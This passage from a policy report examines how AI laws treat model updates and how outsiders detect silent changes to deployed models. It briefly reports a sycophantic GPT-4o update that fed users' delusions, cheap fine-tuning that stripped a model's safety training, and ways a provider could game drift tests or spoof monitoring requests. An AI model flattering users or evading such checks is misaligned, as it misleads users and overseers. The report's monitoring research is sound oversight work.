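A trial typically has a few hundred participants, and the researchers know their names and see them regularly. A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, and its provider has no contact with most of the other people the chatbot affects.

Researchers also owe participants a duty of care. Before anyone signs a consent form, an ethics board must find that the study minimises risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, so consent is an additional protection. Chatbot users have no such board. They would depend much more on a consent requirement, and it would protect them poorly if they could not judge the risks themselves.

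Leaving a trial also has different consequences from refusing an update. A patient who quits a trial keeps the ordinary medical care they are entitled to, but a person who refuses a chatbot update may lose the product altogether, along with whatever they had built around it.

A researcher who adds a blood test can describe it exactly, but AI providers often cannot do the same for an update. Trials also involve uncertainty, and their consent forms can warn of currently unforeseeable risks. Researchers must then tell participants about significant findings as they emerge. An AI provider could likewise promise to tell users when it discovers that an update has changed the model unexpectedly.

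In their sample of telephone records, Cote and colleagues made 8.6 calls for every consent they obtained. Asking takes much less effort for a chatbot provider, which can use a pop-up.

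## What AI laws require when a model is modified

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier-AI laws of California and New York require a company to get consent from the people affected before it updates a model. They require tests, documents or public reports, usually only when a change is large or could be dangerous.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Many of its rules concern "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For employment software, the provider does this without an outside inspector.

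A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if only a customer who already has the system will use it. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

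When a system keeps learning while in use, the Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also list these changes in the instructions it gives deployers. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the Act is far less detailed about acceptance criteria, and for employment software no authority approves the list beforehand.

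The call-centre software that rates politeness from 1 to 5 would be high-risk, because it evaluates workers. Suppose the vendor switches to a harsher language model that it had not planned for. The intended purpose is the same, so the switch is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance. If the vendor had declared that the scores match those of trained human raters 90% of the time, and the new model manages only 75%, the vendor could hardly claim that the switch didn't affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. If the vendor had never measured this, it might see no problem and release the update. A regulator could disagree later, but employees would already have received the lower scores.

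None of these duties has any practical effect yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amending law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by existing product legislation. The rule on repeating an assessment is in section 5 of the chapter, but the requirements a system would be assessed against are in section 2, which does not apply yet.

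If a private company's high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. The vendor of an old hiring tool therefore has a reason to put off a major update, even one that would make the tool fairer.

### What workers and applicants would hear

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which would cover job applicants. Both duties are in section 3, so they also start on 2 December 2027 for employment software.

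Neither provision mentions updates. The Act's preamble describes a substantially modified system as a new one, so a trade union could argue that the employer has to inform staff again. This would be much harder to argue for a smaller update. The notice would only tell employees that the employer is using the system. Article 26 gives them no right to refuse it, whereas a German works council can withhold its agreement to monitoring software.

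The AI Act does require individual consent for one activity, the testing of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market (Articles 60 and 61). Participants must generally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time and ask the provider to disregard the system's decisions about them. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o would not have needed such consent, because a general chatbot is not on the high-risk list. Once a tested system is on the market, the Act no longer requires consent from the people affected by its decisions.

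### A third of the original compute

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The chapter's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce their risks.

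Many companies modify a model that somebody else made, so the Commission had to decide when a modifier becomes a provider. In guidelines of July 2025 it set an indicative threshold. The modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about

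6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which puts the threshold at 3 × 10²⁴. If a bank trains this model further on 100 million tokens of customer emails, it uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, the bank would need to train on 5 trillion tokens. The Commission itself expected few modifications to qualify for now.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, it uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

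Writing a new system prompt or removing a safety classifier involves no training, so the compute used for the modification is zero, however much the model's answers change. If another company had made xAI's "politically incorrect" edit of July 2025 to its own copy of Grok, it would have come no closer to the threshold. Even training can change a model cheaply. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

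The threshold makes more sense as an answer to the Commission's narrower question of who should carry a provider's duties. It would make little sense to give every small firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork the same duties as OpenAI. But the threshold does not measure how much an update matters to the people who use the model. It is also irrelevant to updates by the original provider, who already has those duties.

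### When a provider updates its own model

Under the same guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after starting its main training run is part of that one model's life cycle. By this definition, the GPT-4o of late April 2025 was the same model as the GPT-4o of March. The provider must keep its documentation current, but an update does not by itself create a new model with new duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in more detail how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

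Signatories to the transparency chapter promise to revise a model's documentation for each updated version and to keep earlier editions for ten years after the model's release. The EU's AI Office can request this material, and companies building on the model can get the parts meant for them, but people who only chat with the model have no right to it.

The safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, comes closer to a rule on updates. Before release, the provider gives the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example because the model has become materially more capable through further training, new tools or more time to reason. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. For its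 most capable models, it also updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

This covers much more than the model's weights, but it is aimed at models that become more dangerous. When OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's reasoning time in January 2026, the model got worse, which gave no reason to reconsider whether it could help build a weapon. All signatories to the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Flattery that feeds one user's delusions might count as manipulation, but the Code's definition mainly covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

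### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report on their website before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the long document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

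SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law sets no measurable threshold, so each company writes its own criteria, but readers can at least hold the company to them.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely follows SB 53 and also requires a report for a substantially modified model.

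Neither law offers much protection against the kinds of harm GPT-4o caused. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both treat harm as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident. A sycophantic model harms people one conversation at a time, so a developer could describe the model's catastrophic risks accurately without mentioning sycophancy. The developer may also publish the report at the moment of release, so the laws don't guarantee users any advance warning.

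States also regulate companion chatbots, whose users have protested most about changes. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar provisions and adds protections for minors. Neither law requires notice of a change to the model or the companion's personality, so an operator could repeat Replika's unannounced change of February 2023 without breaking either law. But the duty to have a suicide procedure applies at all times, so an operator whose update stopped the procedure from working would break the law, whether or not it considered the update substantial.

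### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is one of three federal bills on advanced AI under discussion in early December 2026, none of which is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July.

As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report before or when deploying a frontier model that is new or "includes a substantial modification". The report would describe the modification and give the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

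The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing the weights. Retraining a model to be more flattering, with the same features in the same app, may not change how the company deploys it. But elsewhere the bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining does count. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write criteria, which could settle whether it does.

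The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess how they handle catastrophic risk and to report at least every six months. These assessments could reveal the combined effect of many small updates, but only on catastrophic risks.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state rules on the same subjects, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as laws it would override. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill and its two rivals would all leave stronger state laws in force.

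Senator Adam Schiff announced one of those rivals, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The requirement would clearly have applied to a launch such as GPT-5's. It would apply to an update like the one in April 2025, which kept the name GPT-4o, only if a modified model counts as a new release.

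The other rival, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle see an update before the public does, but their presence alone would not determine which updates need a fresh evaluation. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models on the public's behalf, without giving users a vote.

The table sets out what the rules on modified models would require. None of them requires the consent of the people an update affects.

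| Rule | Status in December 2026 | New testing | Publication | Notice to people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, substantial modification of a high-risk system | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No test results | None specifically about the change |
| EU, duty to inform workers | Delayed to December 2027 for employment software | No | No | Before use, with no mention of updates |
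| EU Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | In effect for signatories | Yes, if the case for the model's safety no longer holds | Summary, where needed to reduce risk | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | Only through the public report |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | Only through the public report |
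| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | As the framework provides, plus outside assessment of the largest developers | Yes | Only through the public report |

### Three triggers instead of "material change"

Abraham and Bucknall object that AI rules rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to measured behaviour. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

Under a capability trigger, a provider would have to fully re-evaluate a model after an update that moves the model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives the model a new dangerous ability.

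A drift trigger would compare how the model answers a large, fixed collection of prompts before and after the update. If the answers differed by more than a set amount, the provider would have to update its documentation. The comparison could use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can measure how much their meanings differ.

A component trigger would apply whenever a provider changed a listed component, regardless of the change's effect. The list includes system prompts, safety classifiers, routing, tools and the amount of computing a model may use per answer. The provider would have to log the change publicly within a fixed time.

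The component trigger would fill the most obvious gap in existing law. It would have covered Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code, so users who noticed shorter answers could have looked up what had changed that week.

The drift trigger seems the most likely of the three to detect a change like GPT-4o's in April 2025, because a model that praises everything writes noticeably different answers. But that trigger would only require the provider to revise a document. Sycophancy would lead to a full evaluation only if the benchmarks or safety tests already measured it. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds as illustrations and do not specify which behaviours should matter or how much drift is too much.

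They also warn that providers could optimise for the tests. If the collection included 200 prompts from people who want to stop taking their medication, a provider could train the model to answer those carefully while it still praised reckless business plans. Regulators could change the prompts regularly or let qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Abraham and Bucknall expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

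A log of changed components is harder to game in this way because it has no score to improve, but a provider can leave out a change. Outsiders would then have to detect the change themselves, and by Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want the law to protect researchers who test models in good faith.

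## Detecting a change from outside

Nobody can enforce a rule on updates if only the provider can tell that a model has changed. A user who notices colder replies needs a way to show that the model is different, and a regulator needs a way to check a company's log. Both can start from what the company publishes or test the model themselves.

### What providers publish

The Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026, rates how well companies disclose changes to their models after release. It covers nine providers and seven hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock, that run other developers' models. It rates providers on 29 practices, such as letting customers stay on a fixed version and keeping a public log of changes.

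Meta scored lowest among the providers, with 21.6% against an average of 44.4%. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so a second rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The scores measure what a company discloses, so a low score doesn't show that the company has been changing its models in secret.

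All nine providers put dates or version numbers in their model identifiers, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in its published safety tests. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't specify which dated snapshot was tested, such as the "gpt-5-2025-08-07" offered in OpenAI's API. Anthropic comes closest because it names the snapshot it evaluated, but customers can't confirm that they are using that snapshot. None of the seven providers with a chatbot names the snapshot the chatbot uses.

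The alias "deepseek-chat", for example, had ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented them, but an undated safety test of "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of the ten.

The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's API lacks. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate keeps old deployments available and identifies each one by a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files change. Fixed, identifiable versions are evidently practical, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

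Outsiders who test a model may breach the terms of six of the nine providers. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the scorecard, forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the development of competing products, and they could apply those restrictions to benchmarking. The legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall propose could be limited to non-commercial testing, which might exclude a software vendor that tests a model to protect its own customers.

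### Comparing answers from two dates

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two different answers to one question prove nothing. An outsider has to compare the pattern across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that does this. To check for an update, a user would:

1. Send the model a fixed set of prompts before the update, several times each, and save the answers. Gao and colleagues used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and about ten continuations of each.
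2. Send the same prompts again later, with the same settings.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the old and new answers:

   distance = similarity within the old set + similarity within the new set − 2 × similarity between the sets

5. Shuffle all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

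Suppose answers match at 40% of positions within the old set, 42% within the new set and 35% between the two. The distance is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12, and the random splits show whether chance could easily have produced a distance this large.

The first step causes the most trouble in practice, because someone who becomes suspicious in May can't collect April's answers unless the provider still offers the old snapshot. So somebody has to start monitoring before anything seems wrong.

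In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model was running at lower precision or carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as AI-written. It was much less likely to detect the mildest reduction in precision.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 endpoints (points of access to a model) at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with a reliable original, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the original. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and state that no company saw the results before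 publication.

Failing such a test is stronger evidence that a model has changed than passing is that it hasn't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to other firms' models, used the same test and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official one. The paper cautions that passing does not prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. If a provider made its model more flattering about business plans, the Wikipedia passages might not reveal it. They might still do so, because training tends to affect more than the behavior it targets. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, they could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles.

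### Sending one letter every hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing a single model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $146 with Model Equality Testing and 14 cents with the paper's own method.

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. It does this about ten times and averages the values for each token, because they fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed the model. Later it repeats the whole procedure and calculates

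S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

If two tokens had averages of −0.5 and −2.0 before, and −0.7 and −1.6 after, S would be (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. Random reshuffling again shows whether chance could explain a value that large.

To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered variants of each of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of further training on one example. When it compared a model with an altered variant and with itself, it gave the altered variant the higher score 91.5% of the time. The figure was 67% for Model Equality Testing and would be 50% for guessing.

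Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged only very large jumps, and still found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that OpenAI kept those versions stable.

They had also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. An outsider can therefore detect a change without learning what the company did.

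This method only works when a provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints do. A single token may also not reveal a change that appears later in the answer, such as a tendency to stop sooner. And the letter "x" would never trigger a safety filter for questions about suicide, or the router that moved emotional conversations away from GPT-4o, so the method would miss changes to either.

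A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and keep returning the old answers to them. It could also require longer outputs than the monitoring needs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made this kind of monitoring more expensive there, whatever OpenAI's reason.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to monitor models that don't return probabilities. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), to zero. The model then normally picks the most likely token every time, and a small update usually doesn't change which token that is.

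For some prompts, however, two tokens are practically tied for most likely next token. Tiny variations in the computation then make the model alternate between them, and even a slight change to its weights can break the tie, which makes these prompts useful for detecting changes. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change, relative to the random noise, almost always grows without limit if two tokens are tied, but shrinks to nothing if one is the clear favourite.

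The monitor sends a large number of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. At every later check, it sends each of the five prompts three more times and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, which is far too often for a single prompt to show a change. This would happen on all five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks (a probability of (¼)⁵), so a model that suddenly stops alternating on all five has very probably changed.

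In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They left out expensive endpoints, so the results are less informative about the most powerful models.

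The costs in this table are for checking one model every hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per year | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Saved answers to a set of prompts | $146 | Behaviour that the prompts don't touch |
| Log-probability tracking | An API that reports log probabilities | $0.14 | Changes after the first token, or on particular topics |
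| Tracking near-ties | Prompts with two equally likely first tokens | $2.20 | The same, and models that hide their reasoning |

All three methods are designed for an API. People who use a chatbot generally can't set the temperature or see probabilities, and a provider can change the chatbot without changing the API. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 reached people through ChatGPT, and Grok's altered instructions reached them through X. Someone monitoring a fixed API snapshot of either model might have seen nothing unusual.

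### Finding out whether a change did harm

Methods that detect a single step of training will also detect many harmless changes, such as a move to different chips. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the probabilities stayed the same and the API had only changed how it wrote out the tokens. Gao and colleagues compared their statistical distance with differences in how well the endpoints wrote code, and found only a moderate link (R² = 0.39).

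To find harm, a tester needs tasks with known right answers. Regression testing means giving the same tasks to the old and new versions and counting the negative flips, or newly failed cases. Suppose a company does this with 1,000 prompts:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 110 | 90 |

Of 1,000 prompts, the old version got 800 right and the new one gets 850, so accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points. But the new version fails 60 prompts that the old one got right, which is 6% of the total and 7.5% of the prompts that used to work.

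Some of those failures may be due to chance. Suppose an unchanged model has a 90% probability of answering each prompt correctly. Between two runs, about 9% of prompts (0.9 × 0.1) will go from right to wrong. A tester should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results before blaming an update for negative flips.

Small tests also miss losses that matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

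n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

prompts for each version. A fall of one point, from 95% to 94%, would take about 8,100. The numbers grow quickly for minorities too. If only 2% of a chatbot's users write in Welsh, a random sample needs about 21,500 prompts per version to reveal a fall from 95% to 90% in how well the chatbot serves them. Collecting Welsh prompts deliberately would be much cheaper, but somebody has to think of it.

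Even a large drop in a test score can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which the test treated as part of the program. The result was therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, although many people read it that way. A company whose software ran GPT-4's output automatically would still have had a real regression to fix.

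Chauvin and colleagues note that the two versions were openly different, so the drop did not come from a silent update either. Chishti and colleagues nevertheless describe it as happening "without any version change".

### Testing before switching

A company that builds on a model can make passing regression tests a condition for accepting an update. Chishti and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call such conditions "production contracts" and the decision point a "compatibility gate". The contract for a business software programming assistant might require that more than 95% of its database code pass a set of tests, all its structured data follow the required format, and none of its code contain a known security flaw.

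Each area of risk has its own threshold, so if the new version produces faulty data, the gate holds it back for review, no matter how much its database code has improved. The company can then adapt its prompts, change its own software or switch to a fallback. The company sets its thresholds in advance, as with the FDA's acceptance criteria.

The NTNU trial was too small to show how well this works. It used 25 prompts, so a fall from 95% to 90% would amount to about one extra failure. The researchers tested seven Claude models by hand through the chat website, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logging in users and querying databases stayed fairly stable from model to model, while structured data varied more. But the researchers chose their thresholds by intuition, and the website did not show which snapshot was answering.

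A gate also works only if the company can keep the old version during testing. If the company uses an alias, the provider may replace the model before anyone has run a test, and testing can then only detect the change after it has taken effect.

The tests also reflect the interests of whoever writes them. An employer that uses a model to summarise staff performance will probably check that the summaries are accurate and readable, but may never check whether the new version describes people who write bluntly less favourably. Employees could suggest that test only if they knew the tests existed. A works council is in a better position to ask for it.

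### Faults that nobody chose

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what went wrong:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then made the problem worse, and at the peak on 31 August it affected 16%.
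- On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
- In the same days, new code for selecting tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips. Claude sometimes dropped the likeliest next token altogether.

Anthropic had not retrained the models or intended any of these effects, so it could not have asked for consent beforehand. Requiring the company to tell users once it understood the problem would have made more sense, and Anthropic did publish a detailed account.

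Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

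Outside monitoring might not have been much quicker. When the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, only about 2 of the 250 answers in a typical Model Equality test would have come from the wrong servers, probably too few to affect the result. Follow-up requests also tended to return to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and some had many, while others noticed nothing. A monitor whose requests reached healthy servers would have detected no problem.

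The decline in Claude Code in March and April 2026 was similar, except that two of its three causes were deliberate changes with unexpected drawbacks. This time an outsider produced detailed evidence. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 files recording Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls (times the model used another program). According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that Claude more often edited code without researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but it closely matches the symptoms.

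Laurenzo could do this because the records covered the periods before and after the change. The audit also measured how Claude worked, not only whether it got the right answer. That probably made the decline easier to see than on Anthropic's own tests, which initially failed to reproduce it. Anthropic's staff were also partly using different builds of the program from the public, and two internal experiments happened to mask the bug.

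One of the deliberate changes shows that deemed consent, in this case treating unchanged settings as agreement, can mislead a developer. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, it explained the decision in the program. After complaints, it added notices and a selector so that users could change the setting more easily. Most users kept the lower default, but enough of them told Anthropic they would prefer the more intelligent setting that the company reversed the change on 7 April.

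### Measuring a shift in values

Even without an answer key, a tester can measure which way a model leans and whether the lean has changed. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this for models in training. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had each model answer every question five times. They then used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

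The drift for each stance on a topic is

drift = average probability of the stance after − average probability before.

The results depended heavily on the training data. Training one small Llama model on real conversations between people and chatbots raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on a set of synthetic instructions raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. A provider that changes its training data to make a model more useful could accidentally shift the model's politics.

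Bhatia and colleagues compared open models' answers at different stages of training, and an outsider could ask a deployed model the same questions before and after an update. That would take 2,750 answers per version, which a university or consumer organisation could easily collect. Comparisons of deployed versions are still rare, but one study found that GPT-5 became less likely to reinforce delusions between August and October 2025.

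Refusals are the easiest to measure, because the tester only has to count them. By the same formula as for accuracy, about 430 prompts per version are enough to detect a rise in refusals from 5% to 10%. Whether that rise is an improvement depends on what the model is now refusing. Most people will welcome more refusals to help with poisoning someone, but patients may be worse off if the model refuses more questions about the side effects of a medicine.

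To detect a change in sycophancy, a tester could ask each version of the model to rate 200 business plans twice, first presenting each plan as the user's own and then as a stranger's. If the old version rates the same plan half a point higher when it is the user's, and the new version rates it two points higher, the update has made the model more flattering. Comparing the versions' average ratings alone would not show this, because the average could also rise if the new version rates everyone's plans higher.

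Political tests need similar care. A tester who asked the two Grok releases about abortion only in a neutral voice would have missed that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users.

Using one AI model to grade another brings back the original problem, because the grader can change too. If a consumer group grades a chatbot's answers in April and again in June, and the grader's provider updates it in May, the group may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot. The group should keep the April answers and have the same version of the grader mark both sets together.
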